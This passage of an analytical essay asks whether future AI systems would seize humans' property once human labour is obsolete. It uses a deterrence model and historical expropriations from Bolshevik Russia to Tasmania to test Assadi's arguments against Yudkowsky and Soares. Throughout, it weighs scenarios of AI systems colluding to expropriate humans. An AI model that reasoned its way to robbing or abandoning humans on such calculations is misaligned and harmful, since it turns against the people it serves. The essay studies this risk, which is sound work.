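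Other costs of a seizure make humans safer. If taking a 10% share from humans also destroyed 5% of each AI system's wealth, by frightening investors or starting a war, the necessary *q* would fall from 0.22 to about 0.12. Similarly, if frightened workers demanded higher wages, their employers would gain less from the seizure.

Partial expropriation could help or harm humans. Suppose AI systems took only a tenth of the humans' 10%. Each system would gain about 1%, so a 2% chance that the rule would spread would be enough to deter them. But taking a little might cause much less alarm than taking everything. If that lowered *q*, the chance that the rule would spread, to 1%, the AI systems would go ahead, and they could do the same again later.

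The average AI system's interests may not decide the outcome either. A system that can never become obsolete has an *h* of zero, so it faces no risk, whatever *q* is. If such systems held most of the power, the risk to the others would not be enough to prevent expropriation. If they held less than half, they would need allies, whose share of the seized property would have to make up for their own risk.

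### Would the rule spread?

Researchers could in principle measure the human share of wealth and how quickly AI systems become obsolete. The main dispute is over *q*. Assadi expects exceptions to property rights to grow, which implies a large *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares imply that *q* is close to zero by comparing humans to hens, whose owner can take their eggs without frightening his neighbours.

The disagreement about *q* matters most when humans own between 1% and half of all wealth, because a *q* of 5% and a *q* of 50% then lead to opposite conclusions. If humans owned half, the inequality would fail whichever side was right. If they owned 1%, even a 2% chance that a rule against humans would reach AI systems could be enough to deter robbery, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have to be very confident that it never would.

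The coalition model offers one way to calculate *q*. When AI-5 and AI-4 share the world with humans whose power is 1.5, AI-4 is certain to be next, so *q* is 1. When AI-5, AI-4 and AI-3 share it with humans whose power is 0.1, no AI system is next, so *q* is zero. In this model, an AI system's fear of being next depends entirely on the balance of power among the AI systems. Assadi describes a different fear, about what AI systems would learn about the rules from a seizure. He argues that as long as AI systems have to predict each other's future behaviour from past behaviour, how they treat humans will affect how much they trust each other.

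AI systems would have less to fear from a rule that allowed seizing property from humans than from one that allowed seizing it from any owner who no longer works. But they might doubt the stated reason for a seizure, because a group willing to invent an exception for a 10% gain might invent another when obsolete AI systems owned 10%.

*q* is large only if robbing humans makes an AI system much more likely to be robbed later. Suppose an AI system thinks it has a 30% chance of losing its savings once it is obsolete if humans keep theirs, and a 40% chance if they don't. Then *q* is only 10%, the difference between the two. An AI system certain that its successors would rob it anyway would have a *q* of zero and might as well take its share of the humans' property now, so great distrust among AI systems could be as dangerous for humans as complete trust.

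Even a system with a high *q* might not help defend the humans. Suppose 1,000 AI systems would each lose a net 5% of their wealth if somebody robbed the humans. If one system's help reduced the chance of the robbery by only 0.1 percentage points, helping would be worth 0.005% of its wealth, so each system would leave the others to pay for the humans' defence. A police force that AI systems already funded to protect themselves could solve this problem, because defending humans as well might cost very little extra.

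The models also assume that every player cares only about itself. An AI system that cared about humans would have less reason to rob them. If it would give up 1% of its wealth to avoid seeing humans robbed, that alone would roughly offset the temptation to take a 1% share from them. Hatred of humans, or loyalty to other AI systems, could have the opposite effect.

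## What history shows about unproductive owners and weaker peoples

Nobody can yet measure how likely it is that a rule against human owners would later be applied to obsolete AI systems. But governments and conquerors have taken property from many kinds of owners, and historians can sometimes tell who lost property next and whether other people stopped investing. Assadi's main historical evidence is the collapse of the Russian economy under the Bolsheviks.

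### Robbing people who produce

War Communism was the Bolsheviks' economic policy from 1918 to 1921. The new government took over banks, factories and trade, and sent brigades to collect grain from peasants. On the AXRP podcast, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that this may be the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

Economic historians have found a collapse at least that large. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income from production records for nine farm products and sixty industrial ones. A later chapter, Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, gives output as a percentage of its 1913 level, on the territory that became the Soviet Union:

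| Year | National income | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 78 |
| 1918 | 50 | 61 | 31 | 74 |
| 1919 | 43 | 53 | 17 | 49 |
| 1920 | 42 | 50 | 17 | 44 |
| 1921 | 38 | 45 | 16 | 49 |

The First World War had cut Russia's national income by nearly a fifth before Bolshevik policy could have much effect. Income then fell by more than half between 1917 and 1921. Confiscation can't explain all of that fall, because the country was also fighting a civil war, lost Ukraine's grain for a time and had terrible weather in 1921.

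Harrison and Markevich nevertheless think that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the main cause. Half of the decline in large-scale industry happened in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces that saw fighting and by 12% in provinces that saw none. The economy also failed to revive when the fighting stopped, since peasants who got little or nothing for their surplus grain had no reason to grow it. The evidence has gaps, and the records for 1918 are the worst of the period.

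This strongly supports the claim that robbing producers reduces production. But it doesn't answer Filan's objection, because humans in a post-labour economy would produce nothing, so robbing them wouldn't reduce production.

The order in which the Bolsheviks seized property is more relevant to the fear of being next. Their early targets included aristocratic estates, whose owners often lived on rent. The land officially went to the state, but peasant communities took much of it, which gained the Bolsheviks some loyalty. By the early summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks were seizing the peasants' grain. They nationalised large-scale industry that June, and by November 1920 they were nationalising workshops with one or two workers.

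The peasants were in much the same position as Assadi's A systems. They shared in the first seizure and then became victims themselves. But they had not defended the landlords, either because they didn't foresee the danger or because they wanted the land enough to accept the risk. Defending the landlords might not have saved the peasants' grain anyway, since Lenin was already recommending harsh central control in the spring of 1918, when he believed the civil war was over.

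### The English monasteries

The monasteries that Henry VIII closed in the 1530s were closer to human rentiers, since they drew much of their income from land that other people farmed. England and Wales had about 825 monasteries in 1530, which together with cathedrals and parish churches owned about a third of all land. Between 1536 and 1540, Parliament transferred the monasteries' property to the Crown, which quickly sold much of it.

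*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) compares about 16,000 parishes. Three centuries after the dissolution, parishes that had contained monastic property had about 10% less employment in agriculture and correspondingly more in industry. They also had higher wheat yields, more textile mills and more farming patents registered by their inhabitants.

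This is partly because monasteries could not legally sell their land, so it could not pass to whoever would use it best. Former monastic land also had fewer copyholds, a type of tenancy that often fixed the rent permanently. A copyholder who moved to a growing town gave up a low rent, and a landlord who improved the land could not raise the rent. Heldring and colleagues control for many differences between parishes but can't fully rule out another historical cause.

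Their comparison also can't show whether the seizure frightened other owners. If every landowner in England had cut investment by the same proportion, parishes with and without monasteries would have suffered alike, and the study would not detect it. The land market provides better evidence. In Devon, the number of land transactions tripled in the years just after the dissolution. The Crown's own sales must account for some of that, but people would hardly have bought monastic land if they had expected to lose it. Parliament had also protected existing tenancies, so the farmers who worked the land had less to fear than its owners.

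In the autumn of 1536, rumours that the Crown would seize the jewels and silver of parish churches and tax christenings, marriages and burials alarmed some people in Lincolnshire. A rebellion broke out there that October and spread across the north. Some parishes later sold their silver so that the Crown could not seize it.

They were right to worry about the Church's property. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey had closed some twenty monasteries to pay for a college and a school. The act of 1536 covered only monasteries with incomes of up to £200 a year, but the larger ones soon closed too. In 1547 the Crown took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead. The exception grew for more than twenty years, as Assadi would predict.

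The seizures spread only within the Church, however, and not to private landowners. Many landowners bought the monks' land and kept it even when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s. An obsolete AI system's attitude to a seizure of human property would depend on whether it thought its own position was more like the chantries' or the private landowners'.

Most of the monks survived. Many received pensions, and they could take other jobs. Henry VIII had some abbots executed, but he had no general wish to kill monks once he had their land.

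### Landlords and princes

Land reform after the Second World War targeted people for living on rent. In Japan, under American occupation, the government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords and most of what other landlords rented out, and resold it to the tenants. It fixed the price in yen, and inflation soon made the payments nearly worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth. In Taiwan, a reform in 1953 let landlords keep about three hectares of average rice land. The government paid them for the rest in bonds tied to the price of crops and in shares of state companies.

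Both economies grew very quickly over the next two decades. American aid and export industries helped, so the reforms were not the only cause, but investors clearly didn't flee. Factory owners could see that a rule about rented farmland did not apply to factories. Many property owners also regarded the reforms as protection against a communist revolution, in which they would have lost far more. In Taiwan, the ruling Nationalists had recently fled from mainland China and owned little of the land they were redistributing.

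These cases are discouraging for human landowners. Filan's narrower rule, which would protect only owners who do useful work, is close to the one Japan and Taiwan applied to farmland. The farmers who gained from it would also grow old, but that did not make them defend the landlords. AI systems with savings in computing companies might consider their own property equally safe if humans lost their land. But the landlords kept their homes and some of their property, and could look for work.

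India's princes made a bargain similar to one humans might make with AI systems. After independence in 1947, they gave up their states, and the new constitution guaranteed them yearly payments, known as privy purses. They did no work for this money. They received it in exchange for power they had already handed over, so they had little left to bargain with if India stopped paying.

The law protected the princes for a while. In 1970 a constitutional amendment to end the payments narrowly failed in the upper house of Parliament, and the Supreme Court then struck down an attempt to end them by presidential order. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in the 1971 election, and Parliament passed an amendment ending the payments later that year. The purses were a tiny part of public spending, so a promise isn't safe just because it costs the payer little. Voters resented the princes'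 privileges, and few voters could expect to depend on a privy purse themselves.

Other owners in India had reason to be nervous even before the princes lost their privy purses, because the government had nationalised fourteen large banks in 1969. In 1971 it also weakened the constitutional right to compensation for all owners, and it took over the coal mines soon afterwards. These measures were much larger, so it would be hard to isolate any effect that abolishing the purses had on investment. They suggest that a government willing to break one promise to owners may be willing to break others, even if one breach does not cause another.

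### Enclosure by the majority of wealth

Enclosure in England took property from weak owners rather than idle ones. In many villages, each farmer owned scattered strips in large open fields, and villagers had rights to use common land. Enclosure replaced these with separate private farms. Before the mid-eighteenth century, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner to agree. Parliament then began to approve enclosures if the owners of three-quarters of the land by value agreed, so a few large owners could overrule many small ones.

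Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. Because parishes chose whether to apply, the estimate is based on the success rate of applications from nearby parishes with similar representation in Parliament, which affected a parish's chances but probably not its harvests. The 45% therefore applies to parishes that would enclose if Parliament made it easy. The average effect across all parishes would be 75 to 78% smaller, a gain of about 10 or 11%.

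Enclosure also made land ownership much more unequal. It was expensive, and some people could not borrow to pay for it and had to sell their land. Some common rights also brought no compensation. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed unenclosed.

Karl Marx called enclosure a form of robbery, but it didn't make large landowners feel insecure. Votes on enclosure were weighted by wealth, so they could expect to win the next one too. If AI systems owned 90% of all property, a similar rule would let them rearrange human land without alarming the richest of them, though AI systems with small savings might be more worried.

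Assadi expects AI systems to lose more than they gain from a seizure, but the higher yields show that reorganising property can increase output, at least if the change is orderly and the new owners use the land better. Humans might be poor users of land by the standards of advanced AI systems. But the landowners who enclosed land still needed workers, and people who lost their land could look for jobs on farms or in towns.

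### Conquest

People who expect AI systems to rob humans often point to conquests in which technologically advanced societies killed many people in less advanced ones and took their land. On AXRP, Filan attributes this comparison to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, among others.

Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. He attributes the exceptions to an enormous gap in ability and to the two sides not having started out under the same system of property. His general claim is fair, but the details of his examples are less reassuring than he suggests.

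One example is Mexico, where some Aztec nobles did become Spanish nobles after the conquest. The Spanish gave Emperor Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the income from the town of Tacuba, and some of his descendants became counts in Spain. But Hernán Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor, and ordinary people had to give Spanish settlers tribute and labour. The surviving nobles were useful because people already obeyed them, and Assadi himself says keeping them made the country easier to run.

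He also tells a story about the Mongols, who supposedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. That argument worked because the Chinese could produce something to tax. Humans in a post-labour economy could pay taxes out of their rents, but AI systems that seized the land could have all the rent.

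British India fits Assadi's argument better, though he describes only the peaceful part. Some princely families kept their lands and titles throughout British rule. But in the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it annexed the large state of Awadh. Anger at these seizures helped cause the rebellion of 1857, and some of the dispossessed rulers helped lead it. In 1858 Britain promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes, and it largely stopped annexing their states.

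In this case, expropriation alarmed people who could do serious harm to the stronger side, which then changed its policy. The rebels had soldiers, many of whom the Company had trained. Britain also valued the princes because several had helped to defeat the rebellion. India took over the state of Hyderabad in 1948, but its ruler kept a large private fortune and received one of the privy purses. This contradicts Assadi's statement that the royal house lost its property that year.

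#### The Cherokee

Assadi contrasts two presidents' policies towards the Cherokee, who lived in what is now the south-eastern United States. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting and adopt modern farming. They might then need only a tenth of their land, and the United States could get the rest through partly forced sales. Assadi calls this plan economically rational, though not just. Andrew Jackson broke the treaties and drove the Cherokee out, which Assadi considers irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States.

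Jefferson and Jackson differed less than this contrast suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native American claims to land in the state. The next year he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay. He also considered moving the eastern tribes across the Mississippi. His policy was less violent than Jackson's, but even if it had worked as planned, the Cherokee would have lost most of their land.

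The Cherokee did much of what Jefferson had asked. They took up modern farming, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper. They also had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. A small faction then signed a treaty giving up the land, though most Cherokee objected. In 1838 the army began forcing the rest west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

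Neither of Assadi's explanations fits the Cherokee case well. The gap in ability was modest and shrinking, and the Cherokee had legal rights that the Supreme Court recognised. Assadi could reply that they never lived under the same law as their neighbours, since Georgia did not let them testify against white people in court. That is a good reply, but it makes shared property law a demanding condition. To meet it, humans would need AI systems to enforce human claims against other AI systems, even when the land was valuable.

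Assadi also blames racism, which AI systems need not share. But greed played a part too, because the land was good for cotton and prospectors had found gold on it. Settlers and the state got most of the benefit, while the army and taxpayers bore much of the cost.

The removals frightened other tribes. The Seminole of Florida fought for seven years to avoid being removed, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in that war. White landowners had no such reason to fear, because race determined whose land could be taken. Their property remained secure and the cotton economy boomed. In this respect the Cherokee case supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that AI systems could rob humans and still trust each other.

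#### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case where total expropriation was clearly rational. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. He compares the Tasmanians Europeans met around 1800 to humans of half a million years ago, and says they had no authorities the Europeans could negotiate with. Colonists killed many of them in a war over land in the 1820s and early 1830s.

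Some of this needs correcting. The Tasmanians had few tools, but they were modern humans. They lived in clans with recognised leaders, and in the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to surrender. So negotiation was possible, but the colony had little interest in a fair agreement. It sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. On AXRP, Assadi tentatively called it Baffin Island, which is in Arctic Canada. Most of the exiles died, many from disease.

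He also says that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", apart from a small population descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters. But a Tasmanian Aboriginal community exists today. Many of its members trace their descent to those families, and it has recovered some of its land.

The size of the gap between two peoples seems to be a better predictor of whether the weaker one survives than of whether it keeps its property. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland had better canoes and more contact with outsiders than Aboriginal Tasmanians, and they survived in larger numbers. But the British also took their land without treaties, on the theory that it had belonged to nobody, and Australia's High Court did not reject that theory until 1992.

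Filan points out that the gap between humans and AI systems will presumably become as large as the one in Tasmania. Assadi agrees, but expects that humans and AI systems will have shared a property system for a long time by then. His case therefore depends on his second explanation. The monks and the Indian princes had the protection of the same courts as the people who took their property. They lost the property anyway, but most kept their lives. A shared legal system doesn't always protect people's lives, however. German Jews were citizens with ordinary property rights until the Nazis took those rights away and then murdered those who had not escaped. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, and he doesn't rule out that some AI systems will have nationalist ideologies of their own.

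### People who can no longer work

Old age is the human experience most like obsolescence, because nearly everyone who works can expect to stop one day. If Assadi is right, societies should treat old people well even when they have nothing more to offer.

Many societies support old people, including hunter-gatherer groups that share their kills. But old people in such groups often still contribute. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, grandmothers dig up tubers that help to feed their grandchildren. Some societies have abandoned or killed people who became helpless. The Aché of Paraguay, who moved camp often when they lived in the forest, sometimes left behind or killed old people who could not keep up. The Aché could all expect to grow old themselves, so the fear of being next was not always enough to protect the helpless when supporting them was very hard.

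Property and courts could give old people a stronger position. In medieval England, a peasant too old to farm could hand over her land to a child, or even a stranger, in return for food, clothing and a place to live. The manor court recorded the agreement and could return the land to her if the new holder broke it. The villagers on the court's juries would grow old too, and might need a similar agreement themselves.

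This is close to what Assadi hopes AI systems would do for each other and for humans. But the old villager's neighbours were all certain to age, whereas some AI systems might never become obsolete.

### What changes when one side is not human

In all of these cases both sides were human, which helped the weaker side. Conquerors married into the families of the people they conquered and learned their languages. They also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Some members of the stronger side spoke up for the weaker one. The missionary Samuel Worcester, for example, went to prison in Georgia and brought the case that the Cherokee won. AI systems might have no family ties to humans and no need for their work, although some might sympathise with them. But many of the worst seizures involved racial hatred or revenge, and AI systems might have neither.

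The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over most of their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many animals for slaughter because they had to keep feeding them even when there was no work, not because they were hostile to them.

Horses could not own land, so they had no rent to live on when their work lost value. They are therefore a good comparison for humans who own nothing, but not for those who own land or shares. The country now has several million horses again, mostly for riding, racing and company, and most of them are alive because someone likes having them and can afford to feed them.
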